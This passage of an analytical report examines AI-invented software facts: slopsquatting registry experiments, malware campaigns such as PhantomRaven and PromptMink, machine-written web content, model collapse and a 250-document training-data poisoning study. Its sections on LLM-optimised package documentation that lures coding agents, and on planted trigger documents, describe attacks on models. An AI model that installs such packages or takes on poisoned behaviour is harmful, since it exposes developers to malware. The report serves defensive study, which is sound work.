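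Alternatively, many of the agents may never have opened an llms.txt file. The same wrong command may also have appeared on ordinary documentation pages, which neither study examined. In that case, correcting the llms.txt file alone would not solve the problem.

Linehan's figures are also based on requests, which show that a program fetched a file but not that it acted on the contents. The 97% is a share of files, so a file that nobody needs counts as much as one that thousands of programmers depend on. A company with popular software can learn more from its own server logs.

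### The missing audits

Neither of these studies measured how often AI-written documentation is wrong. A brief search found no audit that counts the false statements in a sample of AI-written tutorials, README files or project wikis. Eriksen's scan of README files across the npm registry comes closest. It found that "a lot" of the packages named in `npx` commands did not exist, but Eriksen gives no total, and people presumably wrote many of those files.

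Such an audit would need a sample of documents known to come from models, a similar sample written by people, and a check of every claim against the facts on the day of publication. People also publish wrong commands, as users' attempts to install cv2 show, so without the human sample researchers could count errors but could not tell how many to attribute to models. Both samples would be hard to find, since few authors state whether they used a model.

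The benchmark results don't measure how many invented names appear in published text, because authors may correct a model's answer before they publish it. Suppose 4 of every 100 package names a model writes are invented. If nobody checks the names, as seems to have happened with react-codeshift, all four will reach the reader. If the author catches two, about 2% of the published names will be wrong. If the author runs every command and removes those that fail, almost none will be.

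Running a tutorial's commands before publication can expose an invented package, but not errors such as a wrong licence. Published tutorials may therefore contain fewer invented packages than the AI-generated answers they came from, but just as many invented ecosystem facts, though nobody appears to have tested this.

### Invented facts that reached the projects themselves

Soundslice is a music-learning website with a tool that converts pictures of sheet music into interactive scores. In July 2025, its co-founder Adrian Holovaty wrote in a blog post that people had begun uploading screenshots of ChatGPT conversations containing guitar tablature typed as plain text. ChatGPT had been telling people they could enter this tablature on Soundslice and hear it played, but the site had never had that feature.

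New users were arriving with a false expectation, so the company had to either post a warning or build the feature, and it chose to build it. Holovaty was glad to help people but uneasy about developing software in response to misinformation. The case shows that demand for an imaginary feature can be large enough for its supposed provider to notice, but the only source is the company's own account, which doesn't establish how many people ChatGPT had misled.

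Later audits are also harder when an invented feature or package has since been created. Someone who checks ChatGPT's old answer against the Soundslice website today will find it correct. Similarly, an existence check for react-codeshift has succeeded since somebody registered the package on 14 January 2026, although the instructions in the skills are still wrong.

The other case concerns curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. Its developers ask outsiders to report security flaws, and for years they paid for valid reports. Some people submitted text from language models without checking it. One report, in May 2025, claimed that curl had a serious flaw in its handling of HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's main protocol. A curl developer pointed out that a function named in the report did not exist in the libraries curl uses for HTTP/3.

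Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, estimated in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's security reports were low-quality AI output, and that about 5% of all reports had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. The first figure depends on the developers judging correctly which reports a model wrote, and many invalid reports come from human mistakes. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive for bad reports.

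These readers were best able to recognize the error because they knew the code and could search it for the missing function. They still had to spend time on each report, since dismissing a real flaw would be dangerous. A beginner reading a tutorial lacks both their knowledge and their reason to be suspicious.

### How a false claim comes to look confirmed

Checking a claim against a second source fails if the second source copied the first. Before January 2026, a programmer who got the name react-codeshift from a model and searched for it on GitHub would have found hundreds of repositories that seemed to use it. A model with web search could make the same mistake and cite one of them as evidence. The copies may also enter the training data of later models.

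Only the npm registry would have shown that nobody had published the package named in the repositories. If an attacker had registered the name first, the programmer would have found the same name in the model's answer, the skills and npm, even though it came from one mistake in all three.

The cases above document separate parts of this circle. Eriksen showed that people copy generated instructions without checking them, and the Pandex researchers showed that agents find and follow wrong instructions in company documentation. Neither traced an invented claim from a model to a published page and then into another model's answer.

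### What a reader can check

The text itself offers only a few clues that a claim is false. A tutorial may give two different versions of the same package or contain an unfilled placeholder. These are good reasons for doubt, but their absence is little evidence that the text is accurate. The react-codeshift commands, for example, had correct syntax, sensible file paths and a name that followed the usual conventions. Readers need evidence from outside the text to detect other false claims.

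| Question | Where to look | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does the package exist? | The registry | Somebody may have registered an invented name |
| Did it exist when the author wrote the text? | The package's creation date and the text's first publication date | Pages often show only the date of the last update |
| Is it the package the author meant? | The install instructions in the project's own repository | Official instructions can also be wrong, as Clerk's were |
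| Do several sources agree independently? | Fork and commit histories, or identical wording | Pasted copies and translations may hide their origin |
| Did a model write it? | A statement by the author, or leftover chatbot markers | Clean text is consistent with either answer |

Some ecosystem facts are easier to check than others. The registry lists a package's versions, and the licence file in its repository normally shows which licence applies. No comparable record exists for a claim that thousands of companies use a package or that it is the standard choice for some task. Download counts are a poor substitute because they include mirrors, scanners and repeated automatic installations. A reader who cannot find the source of such a claim cannot tell whether the author looked it up, remembered it wrongly or copied it from a model that made it up.

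## What registries and attack reports show

An invented package name becomes dangerous only when somebody publishes a package under it. A registry shows when each package appeared, but not why the publisher chose the name or whether the people who installed the package got the name from a model. Most disagreements about slopsquatting come from this missing information.

### The huggingface-cli test

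Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, makes a command-line tool called huggingface-cli. In 2023 the tool came with the package huggingface_hub, and PyPI had no package called huggingface-cli. Lanyado, who had moved to Lasso Security, noticed that models kept recommending `pip install huggingface-cli` anyway. In December 2023, Lanyado published an empty package under that name to see how many people would install it.

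Lanyado reported more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads in three months. Automated scanners download new packages too, so Lanyado also published a nonsense-named dummy package that nobody had a reason to install. Its download count should show roughly how many downloads come from scanners alone. However, the report gives neither that count nor the calculation behind the 30,000. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* (2024), a news summary of the research, reports more than 15,000 downloads between December and March, and neither source explains the difference.

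Even with the dummy's count, the comparison would have limits. Scanners may check a package more often if its name resembles a well-known company's product than if it is a random string. The comparison also wouldn't distinguish downloads by people from downloads by build servers, which reinstall a project's packages every time they test it. A project that runs 50 tests a day could produce 4,500 downloads in 90 days.

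A download also doesn't show where the name came from. A person who knows that the command is huggingface-cli might guess that the package has the same name, just as people try to install cv2. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* lists generated code, bad advice on forums and user error as possible sources. It adds that Hugging Face had used the wrong name in one of its own projects and removed it after Lanyado contacted the company.

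The best-known copy of the command was in the installation instructions for Alibaba's GraphTranslator. According to The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024), it was there by February 2024. Lanyado's package already existed by then, so anyone at Alibaba who tested the command would have seen it succeed.

The test proves that many computers fetched a stranger's package under a name that models were recommending. If the package had contained malware, some of them would have run it. But the test is a poor guide to the typical invented name, because huggingface-cli is the name of a very popular tool, and few invented names are. Even 15,000 downloads in three months is more than 160 a day, while react-codeshift got one to four a day after its first day.

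### How often strangers register invented names

In April 2026, Churilov sent PyPI's security team and the security company Socket a list of the package names that all five tested models had invented. The next day, Churilov accidentally put the same list in a public code repository and an open research archive. The list stayed public until 7 November.

Churilov used the mistake as a natural experiment. If publishing invented names attracts attackers, strangers should have registered the names on the list more often than similar unpublished names. Churilov wrote down the groups and the main test before looking up any registrations, but the only proof of this is Churilov's own record of changes.

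For the main test, Churilov compared the universal names with names that exactly four of the five models had invented. The comparison used only names with a counterpart of similar length and frequency in the other group, which left 87 published and 101 unpublished names.

| Group | Names | Registered within about six months | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published names in the main test | 87 | 0 | 0% |
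| Unpublished names in the main test | 101 | 2 | 2.0% |
| All published names | 104 | 1 | 1.0% |
| All unpublished names | 2,178 | 24 | 1.1% |

In the main test, the registration rate was 2.0 percentage points lower for published names (95% confidence interval −6.9 to +2.5). The data fit any true difference in that range, including none. Churilov stresses that the interval excludes an increase of more than 2.5 points, but strangers registered only about 1% of invented names overall, so an increase of that size would more than triple the rate.

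The upper limit also depends on the comparison group. When Churilov compared all 104 published names with all 2,178 unpublished ones, the interval ran from −1.1 to +4.2 points, and the upper limit would be an almost fivefold increase.

The groups were too small to reliably detect anything but a large effect. Churilov calculated that the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if publication raised the registration rate from 1% to about 10.5%. Finding no registrations among 87 names also doesn't rule out a low registration rate. If each published name had a 3% chance of being registered, a group of 87 would still contain no registrations about 7% of the time.

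Few attackers may have seen the list, since people downloaded the archived copy 20 times and made one public copy of the repository. The result might not hold for a list that spread through attackers' forums. Attackers also don't need a published list, because they can prompt the models themselves.

### What the registrants published

Of 2,282 names that the models had invented in April, strangers had registered 25 by early November, 22 on PyPI and three on npm. For the 24 unpublished names among the 25, the median time from 30 April to registration was 89 days.

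Only one published name was registered. It appeared in an earlier version of Churilov's paper, and somebody claimed it 47 days after that version came out. Churilov downloaded the package without installing it and found no code, only a file describing the package. A researcher or defender may have reserved the name.

Of the other 24, one was an empty package that its publisher described as a name reservation. Another had contained malware, and npm had already replaced it with a harmless placeholder. Churilov did not inspect the files in the remaining 22.

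That makes one confirmed case of malware among 2,282 names in about six months, or 0.04%. The true number could be higher because some of the 22 uninspected packages may be malicious, and so may some of the names Churilov classified as unknown. When PyPI removes a malicious package, its creation date is lost, so nobody can tell whether the package appeared before or after the model's answer.

The number of registrations caused by models could also be lower than 25. Models tend to invent obvious names, and a developer with a new project may pick the same name without consulting a model. Measuring how often this happens would require a comparison set of equally plausible, unclaimed names that no model had produced, which Churilov's study lacked. If strangers also registered 1% of those names within six months, coincidence could explain all 25 registrations.

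### Which names an outsider can claim

Many invented names are not available to attackers. Socket reviewed the 18 npm names on Churilov's original list and judged that an outsider could register 12. The other six were the four names with Ember's prefix, one already published package, and one placeholder npm had put in place of a removed package.

PyPI's security team told Churilov that outsiders could register 41 of the PyPI names on the list, about a third, but did not say which. PyPI's list of prohibited names rules out some of the rest. Others can't be registered because PyPI normalizes names, treating them as identical if they differ only in capitalization or in whether they use a hyphen, underscore or full stop.

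This weakens the natural experiment further. If outsiders could register only a third of the published PyPI names, publicity could have affected only that third, which is far fewer than 87 names. The unpublished names probably include many unavailable ones too, but nobody has checked. PyPI and Socket also received the list a day before it became public. Churilov does not report whether PyPI blocked any names in response. Blocking them would have reduced registrations only in the published group.

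Availability differs even more between programming languages. Lanyado's survey also covered Go, which has no central registry and identifies a package by a web address. Many of the invented addresses were under domains or GitHub accounts that someone already owned. The registry for .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, reserves prefixes such as "Microsoft" for particular companies. According to *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, an attacker could have exploited only 2.9% of the Go prompts that produced an invented name, and 21.2% of the .NET ones. A high rate of invented names therefore doesn't always mean a high risk of attack.

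### Names that had carried malware before

At least 23 of the package names that Churilov's models suggested had a history of malware. Thirteen were npm names under which somebody had published malware before the models ran, and npm had replaced each package with a placeholder. The other ten were PyPI names with malware records in OSV from before 2026. Fifteen more npm names belonged to packages that had since been withdrawn, and two of those also had malware records.

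The 13 npm names are not package hallucinations under the definition used here, because each already had a placeholder when the models generated it. For the same reason, an existence check would not flag them.

Churilov calls names with this history natural targets, since models still suggest them after the registry has removed the malware. This is a greater concern for PyPI than for npm, where placeholders stop anyone else from claiming the 13 names and a user who installs one gets a harmless package. PyPI can prohibit a name after removing malware, but Churilov does not report whether it did so for these ten names.

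The 23 should not be counted as slopsquatting attacks. An attacker may have chosen a name years ago because it resembled a popular package, and a model may now produce it for the same reason. Models could also have learned some of the names from security reports, which often include long lists of malicious packages.

### PhantomRaven

Attack reports start with the malware and trace it back to the package name. To show that an attack was slopsquatting, an investigator needs evidence that a model produced the name before anyone registered it, that the package was malicious, and that a victim got the name from a model. Security companies are good at finding malware but usually have little evidence of where the name came from or how the victim found it.

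Among the large campaigns, PhantomRaven has the strongest claim to have used package names fabricated by AI. Koi Security (2025) found 126 malicious npm packages, published from August 2025 onwards, with more than 86,000 downloads. They stole email addresses, details of the user's computer, and passwords and access tokens for services such as GitHub. The packages themselves looked harmless. Each named a dependency stored on the attacker's server, which npm fetched during installation but did not show on the package's page.

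Koi Security states that the attacker chose names that models hallucinate, such as unused-imports, which resembles the real package eslint-plugin-unused-imports. Koi also says that victims who had followed AI recommendations published packages that depend on the malicious ones. But the report includes no model output containing any of the names the attacker chose, and no evidence of where the victims found them.

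Many of the names have a simpler explanation. The real package extends ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code, and ESLint lets users leave out the prefix "eslint-plugin-" in configuration files. Thousands of projects therefore correctly refer to the plugin as unused-imports. Koi's other two examples are also names of real packages without their prefixes, and one of those packages extends Babel, which allows the same shortcut. An attacker could build such a list without a model by removing the prefixes from the names of popular plugins.

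A model could make the same mistake as a person and put the short name in an install command. The names are therefore good candidates for slopsquatting, but people who have never used a model could also install them by mistake. Other names on Koi's list, including those of companies such as Airbnb, GitLab and Twilio, look more like attempts at dependency confusion.

The 86,000 downloads are not a count of victims, because automated systems also download packages. Eriksen saw placeholder packages get 60 to 100 automated downloads each on their first day. At that rate, 126 packages would collect about 7,600 to 12,600 downloads before anyone installed them deliberately, and new versions would probably attract more.

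Durnas also uses unused-imports as an example but is more careful about the cause. The package still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. Durnas suggests these came from people following AI advice, projects that already depended on it, or outdated documentation. Durnas also concedes that "we can't prove what the attackers intend with the names".

The campaign continued after Koi's report. Endor Labs (2026) linked another 88 packages to it, published between November 2025 and February 2026, and found 81 of them still on npm in March. The company later added a note that a security researcher had allegedly published the packages as an experiment. Nobody has publicly confirmed this, but it shows how hard it is to infer a publisher's motive from a package.

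### The npm flood of August 2026

In early August 2026, an attacker published hundreds of malicious npm packages within days, and press coverage soon connected them with slopsquatting. The label comes from OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages*, which counted 788 packages. The title presents the attack as slopsquatting, but the text says only that the names "appear to use AI slop squatted, or randomly generated typo-squatting package names". The Hacker News (2026) repeated the remark and attributed it to the researcher Paul McCarty.

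Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) describes the same campaign, by then at 846 packages, without attributing the names to models. Sonatype's researchers noticed that many names combined a few recurring terms, such as "bigops" and "bnpl", with ordinary words, and concluded that the attacker had automated part of the process. This pattern is as consistent with random generation as with a model's output.

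The security company CloudSEK (2026) later found a better explanation when it recognized the names as those of private packages at the Russian financial group T-Bank, formerly Tinkoff. "Bnpl" stands for "buy now, pay later", one of the group's products. CloudSEK counted 993 packages and could match 850 of the names to T-Bank by prefix alone. Most of the others were general banking terms, and only seven pointed elsewhere.

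Some names included the paths of internal services for leasing, investment accounts and business banking. An outsider could guess the name of a button or menu component, but not these paths. CloudSEK concludes that the attacker had a real inventory of T-Bank's systems, perhaps from a leaked file or a former employee.

The malware supports the same conclusion. CloudSEK decoded a list of nine web addresses in it, three of which belonged to T-Bank's group. When the researchers ran the program, it looked up the bank's internal package server before contacting the attacker, apparently to check whether it was inside the bank's network. OpenSourceMalware had seen the same three addresses and thought they might be decoys or connection tests, but that explanation is hard to reconcile with the names.

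The campaign was therefore dependency confusion, aimed at badly configured installers inside T-Bank. Other evidence supports this. One of the packages has "tinkoff" in its name, according to its OSV entry, *MAL-2026-12847* (2026). In May, Microsoft (2026) had described 33 other malicious npm packages that copied companies' internal names, some of which appear to refer to the Russian bank Sber.

Nobody has published a test in which a model produced any of the 993 names when asked an ordinary question. Such a result would be surprising, because a programmer outside T-Bank has no reason to ask for its internal components. The attacker may have used a model to write the packages or extend the list of names, but that would not make the attack slopsquatting, which depends on what the victim's model outputs.

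A company that treats the flood as slopsquatting might check its models' suggestions, but the effective protection is to stop installers from looking for private packages in a public registry. CloudSEK found no evidence that any of the packages had compromised a system.

### PromptMink and documentation written for models

PromptMink is an attack on coding agents that doesn't depend on invented names. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes the campaign, which the security company ReversingLabs attributes to the North Korean group Famous Chollima. Over seven months, the attackers published more than 300 versions of 60 packages, mostly aimed at developers of cryptocurrency software.

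The campaign used two layers of packages. The outer packages were bait, with useful functions, promotional READMEs and no harmful code of their own, but they depended on inner packages that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallet keys. When npm removed an inner package in October 2025, the attackers published the same code under a new name that day and updated the bait to use it, so they could replace the malicious package without losing the bait's reputation.

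In February 2026, an automated cryptocurrency trading project added one of the bait packages, `@solana-launchpad/sdk`, in a commit that lists Anthropic's Claude Opus model as a co-author. Pezo also found an earlier case on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where an agent wrote that it had used the package to create a cryptocurrency because the package had the function it needed.

Unlike in slopsquatting, the attackers created the package first and the model then found it. The package existed and worked more or less as described, so it would have passed an existence check. A model that never invents packages could still select a malicious package like this one. Defending against this attack requires examining what a package contains, who published it and what it depends on. The attackers made that harder by moving the harmful code into compiled files, which models can't easily read.

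Pezo calls the method "LLM Optimization (LLMO) abuse and knowledge injection", which means writing documentation so that the package looks like a perfect fit for the model's task. Attackers have always written attractive descriptions to deceive people, but Pezo points out that they can now test a description on the same model their victims use before publishing it.

The packages were malicious, and projects built with AI used them. The role of the documentation is less certain. Pezo infers from the number of packages, the style of their READMEs and the two known cases that coding agents were the intended targets. No experiment compared an agent's choices with and without the persuasive text. In the trading project, a person may have told Claude which package to use, since a co-author line doesn't show who chose it.

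### Has anyone fallen victim to slopsquatting?

No public report examined here identifies a person or company that installed malware because a model had invented the package's name. Several cases meet some of these criteria, but none is a fully confirmed attack.

| Case | Did a model produce the name before it was registered? | Did the package contain malware? | Did a victim get the name from a model? |
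|---|---|---|---|
| huggingface-cli | Yes | No, it was empty | Nobody was harmed |
| The npm name in Churilov's data | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| PhantomRaven | Not shown | Yes | Claimed by Koi Security without evidence |
| The August 2026 flood | Not shown, and unlikely | Yes | No known victims |
| PromptMink | No, the package was real | Yes | Possibly, but the name was not invented |

The npm name in Churilov's data is the closest case. A model produced it in April 2026, and somebody then published malware under it. There is no sign of who installed it, or that the attacker knew a model had suggested it.

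Koi Security and Durnas consider the threat established. Koi describes the hallucinated names as part of "active exploitation techniques", and Durnas's article has "Already Happening" in its title. The argument for this view is that researchers have demonstrated each step: models repeat invented names, strangers can register many of them, and both people and agents install what they find. Registering a package is also free, and Churilov's queries to all five models cost only about $1,160. An attacker would need just a few of the names to work.

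One argument that the threat is overstated is that little has happened since Lanyado described the attack in 2023. Only one of 2,282 invented names has a confirmed malicious registration, and the largest campaign labeled slopsquatting turned out not to be slopsquatting. Many of the reports also come from companies that sell protection against malicious packages. These companies have reason to look for such attacks, but also to present familiar attacks under a new name.

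Attackers also have easier methods. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* (2026) reviewed incidents among the security company's customers between July 2025 and June 2026 and found 38 in which attackers used AI or exploited interest in it. In 30, the attackers impersonated AI software, for example with a fake download page for Claude. Only two involved the AI software supply chain. One was a malicious release of litellm, a real package, and the other was a plugin for Claude that fetched code from GitHub. Sophos does not say that a model invented either name.

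The absence of slopsquatting from these cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because Sophos's researchers started with incidents that analysts had already tagged as AI-related. If someone installed a malicious package on a chatbot's advice, analysts might have recorded it as ordinary malware without mentioning the chatbot. Even in the two supply-chain cases, Sophos could not determine whether a person or an agent had started the installation.

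The same problem affects every count of victims. A developer who copies an install command from a chat leaves a record of the command, but usually not of where it came from. By the time anyone discovers the malware, the conversation may be gone, and asking the model again may produce a different answer. Lanyado's test recorded thousands of downloads but had no way to ask the people behind them where they got the package name.

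Coding agents could make confirmation easier, because many keep a log of their reasoning and commands. If an agent installs a malicious package, an investigator can look in the log for where the name first appeared. If the agent wrote the name without having seen it in the user's request, the project's files or a search result, that would be strong evidence that the agent invented it. The package's creation date would then show whether an attacker had registered the name before the agent wrote it.

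## Whether false claims return through training data

If a model invents a package name and someone publishes the name on a page, a later model could learn it from that page and repeat it. This loop has five steps, and researchers have studied some far more than others.

| Step | What researchers have measured | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| A model invents a claim | How often models invent packages in tests | How often they invent most other ecosystem facts |
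| Someone publishes it | Single cases, and the machine-written share of web pages and code | How many of those pages contain invented claims |
| A crawler collects the page | The machine-written share of a large web archive | How much of that text is about software |
| Filtering keeps it | Apparently nothing | Whether an invented install command would survive |
| A later model learns and repeats it | Planted behaviours and one nonsense phrase | Whether the same happens with an invented package |

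### Machine-written pages in web crawls

Common Crawl's archive of web pages, collected through repeated automated crawls, is a major source of training text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 of these crawls between January 2019 and August 2026, leaving out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. They estimated that about 24% of pages in the latest crawl contained text that a model had written or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

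The share of machine-written text was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% on .com sites but about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. It was also higher on sites that few others link to (27.5%) than on the most central ones (11.6%). The study has no separate figure for software documentation.

These estimates depend on correcting for the detector's mistakes. The main detector, Open Pangram, flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from 2019 to 2021, when there was hardly any machine-written text. In tests on labelled text, it caught 72.5% of fully machine-written English. If such a detector flags 25% of a set of pages, and p is the true share of machine-written pages, then 0.725p + 0.045(1 − p) = 0.25, so p is about 30%. The researchers used a more detailed version of this correction that allowed error rates to differ between kinds of page.

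The correction is less reliable outside English, where the detector caught only 36% of machine-written test samples. On bilingual pages, it raised false alarms 28.5% of the time. The researchers added a second detector for pages with English text, but by their own estimate it performed barely better than chance on real web pages. The overall estimate therefore depends mainly on one detector, and its range of 22.9% to 24.4% is probably too narrow.

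Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* used the same archive and detector but reached a much lower figure. About 10% of the English-language pages it sampled in July 2026 showed signs of AI authorship, according to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026). Pew did not correct for pages the detector missed, and it used a stricter cut-off, which flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. It also doesn't mention excluding short pages. Missed pages alone would explain the gap only if Pew's method overlooked about 70% of machine-written pages. That seems too many, since its results matched a more accurate commercial detector's on 96% of pages. The true share for English pages could plausibly be anywhere between the two estimates.

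Estimates are higher for new pages than for the archive as a whole, because the archive also holds many pages from before ChatGPT. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) classified about 35% of websites newly published by mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Pew Research Center also found 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, although only 10% to 15% of pages in a crawl carry a date. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, put the share at about 50% of new English-language articles and found that it had stayed level since early 2025. The three detectors Graphite used wrongly flagged 1.4% to 1.8% of older articles and missed up to 2% of machine-written test articles on average. But those test articles were unedited model output, and text that a person has edited may be harder to detect.

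Machine-written text can make up a steady share of new articles and still be a growing share of all pages, because each year's new pages add to the machine-written total.

Dolezal and colleagues also looked for a rise in factual errors. A model extracted up to five checkable claims from each website, and 50 people searched for evidence about them. Over 33 months, the share of refuted claims did not increase with the share of AI text (correlation −0.19, p = 0.27).

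The test was small, however, because each person checked claims from only five websites. That makes at most 1,250 judgements, or fewer than 40 a month. The test also counted only claims that the checkers could refute. According to The Decoder, Dolezal has acknowledged that AI may be adding claims that nobody can verify. These could easily include invented claims about a package's popularity.

### Machine-written code

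Public code is another source of training data, and researchers estimate how much of it is machine-written in two ways. One is to judge the code by its style. For *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) collected Python functions that people had written, mostly in 2018. They had one model describe each function in English and another write a new function from the description, then trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart. Given one function of each kind, the classifier rates the machine-written one as more likely to be AI-generated about 96% of the time.

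The classifier attributed 30.1% of Python functions from US contributors to AI in December 2024. Estimates for five other countries ranged from 11.7% in China to 24.3% in Germany. Code that a programmer and a model wrote together may be harder to classify than the test examples, and the figures are now two years old.

Style is also an unreliable sign that code was machine-written. *From Tokens to Files* (2026) reports that its detector's false-alarm rate in the worst programming language was about ten times the overall rate. In *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026), the share of code flagged as machine-written fell over time in half of the repositories. The paper suggests that newer models may write more like people. If so, the share could have fallen just because the detector missed more machine-written code.

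The other method is to look for traces that coding agents leave, such as account names, signatures in commit messages and configuration files. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories and found that agents were making over 320,000 commits a month. This is a minimum, because many agents leave no trace. The count also depends heavily on which traces are used. When they searched only for Claude Code's own account, they found 28,154 commits, 3.3% of the 850,157 they found by combining methods.

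*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests (proposed changes) to AI developers' public repositories, and the true share may be higher. For the group it calls fleet operators, another person formally reviewed fewer than 30% of pull requests. Review is one of the few chances to notice an invented package before publication.

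None of these studies counts invented names. README files and tutorials are probably a more important route for false claims back into training data than the functions that Daniotti and colleagues classified. Code that imports a nonexistent package fails when someone runs it, but a wrong command in a README can stay there for years.

### From a crawl to a training set

Developers normally filter a web crawl before training on it, removing duplicates, spam and text that looks low in quality, but they publish few details. A brief search found no measurement of how much machine-written text passes these filters, or how many mentions of invented packages do.

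A filter for readable, well-formatted text would probably keep the react-codeshift instructions, since it would not check whether the package exists. Removing duplicates would probably discard most of the copies. A preference for well-linked websites should lower the share of machine-written text, given the pattern that Visokay and colleagues found, but it would not filter out a wrong command on a large company's own documentation site.

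### Model collapse and the replies to it

The best-known concern about training on generated text is model collapse, a gradual loss of quality over successive models. Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term in 2023 and published their results in *Nature* in 2024. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) summarizes the finding that quality eventually degrades if each model trains only on the output of the one before.

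Suppose each model in a series estimates one number by averaging 1,000 examples. The first model uses real data, and its estimate is slightly off because the sample is limited. Call its expected squared error 1 unit. The second model averages 1,000 examples generated around the first model's estimate, which adds a new sampling error to the first and raises the expected squared error to 2 units. If each later model uses examples generated from the one before it, the tenth has an expected squared error of 10 units.

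*Model Collapse Demystified* (2024) proves the same steady growth for linear regression, a standard method for predicting one quantity from others. After n generations of generated data, the added error is approximately

n × σ₀²φ₀/(1 − φ₀)

where σ₀² is the amount of noise in the data and φ₀ is the number of quantities to estimate divided by the number of examples. With σ₀² = 1 and φ₀ = 0.1, every generation adds about 0.11.

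The main reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), changes one assumption, that new data replaces the old. Each model instead trains on the original data and everything generated since. In the averaging example, the second model has 2,000 examples, half of them real. Its new sampling error affects only half the data, so that error adds (1/2)² = 1/4 of a unit. The third model adds 1/9, the fourth 1/16, and so on. The total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64 units, however many models follow.

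The paper proves a similar limit for linear regression. *Context Collapse* (2026) strengthens this result in the same setting, proving that with probability one the error grows without limit if the data is replaced and stays bounded if the data accumulates. The proof also allows the inputs to vary between generations.

Generated data can do harm even when the error is limited. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) studies a training set in which a fixed share p of the examples is synthetic and follows a slightly wrong rule. Adding more data eventually stops helping, because the error has a floor roughly proportional to p²c², where c measures how wrong the rule is. Doubling the synthetic share from 10% to 20% roughly quadruples this floor.

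The two sides disagree partly about what counts as collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* uses the term for error that grows without limit, and *Strong Model Collapse* uses it for error that stops shrinking, so both results can be true. Both come from simplified models that mix in generated data without selecting it, so they don't predict how much damage a carefully filtered training set would do to a large language model.

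### Losing variety and keeping a false fact

Model collapse can also remove true information. Suppose 1% of a model's sentences about web development mention a certain small package. A sample of 100 of those sentences has a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of never mentioning it. A new model trained only on a sample that omits the package could not learn about it, even if every sentence in the sample were true.

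Some evidence points to reduced variety on today's web. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written websites were on average 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other websites. This finding describes the text now available for training, but does not show the effect of training on it.

The measurements used to study model collapse would not detect the survival of an invented package, because one false name among millions of facts hardly changes a model's average error or the variety of its output.

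Repeated false claims also need a different remedy from model collapse. Keeping the original data can preserve knowledge of a rare package, but that data rarely contradicts a claim about an invented one, since people have little reason to write that a package does not exist until someone has claimed that it does. Accumulating data also keeps the page with the false claim in the training set. A developer could therefore avoid model collapse and still produce a model that repeats a wrong install command.

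### How few documents can change a model

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) give a reason to think that a false claim may matter even if it is rare in a huge training set. The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through each model's training text.

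Each planted document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger but behave normally otherwise. To test this, they gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output, a measure of how unpredictable text is. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged.

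With 250 planted documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The same number of planted documents worked for the largest and smallest models, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. In the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

This suggests that a larger training set does not automatically dilute a repeated accidental error. But a planted trigger differs from an invented package, partly because the trigger phrase had no other meaning in the training data, so the models had nothing to unlearn. A question about updating React code, by contrast, has correct answers in the training data, including the real tool jscodeshift, and these compete with the invented name.

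The test prompts also contained the trigger. A programmer who asks for a tool does not normally supply the invented name, so the model would have to connect that name with an ordinary question. The researchers also tested these models straight after pretraining, before the further training that chatbots go through. In another experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened this behavior.

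The number 250 is therefore not a threshold for false package names. Nobody has tested whether the copied react-codeshift instructions, which are almost as numerous, would have a similar effect. An invented name might need more documents than a trigger because it has competition, or fewer because it already fits patterns that models have learned.

### A nonsense phrase that models learned

"Vegetative electron microscopy", a phrase with no scientific meaning, is a documented case of models picking up an accidental error. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) traces it to two unrelated mistakes. Software used to digitize two papers from the 1950s joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The phrase then appeared in English text in two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, probably through mistranslation. The Farsi words for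 "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a real technique.

By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase. Elsevier at first defended it as a short way of describing electron microscopy of "vegetative structures", according to Retraction Watch (2025). It later issued a correction, as Snoswell and colleagues report.

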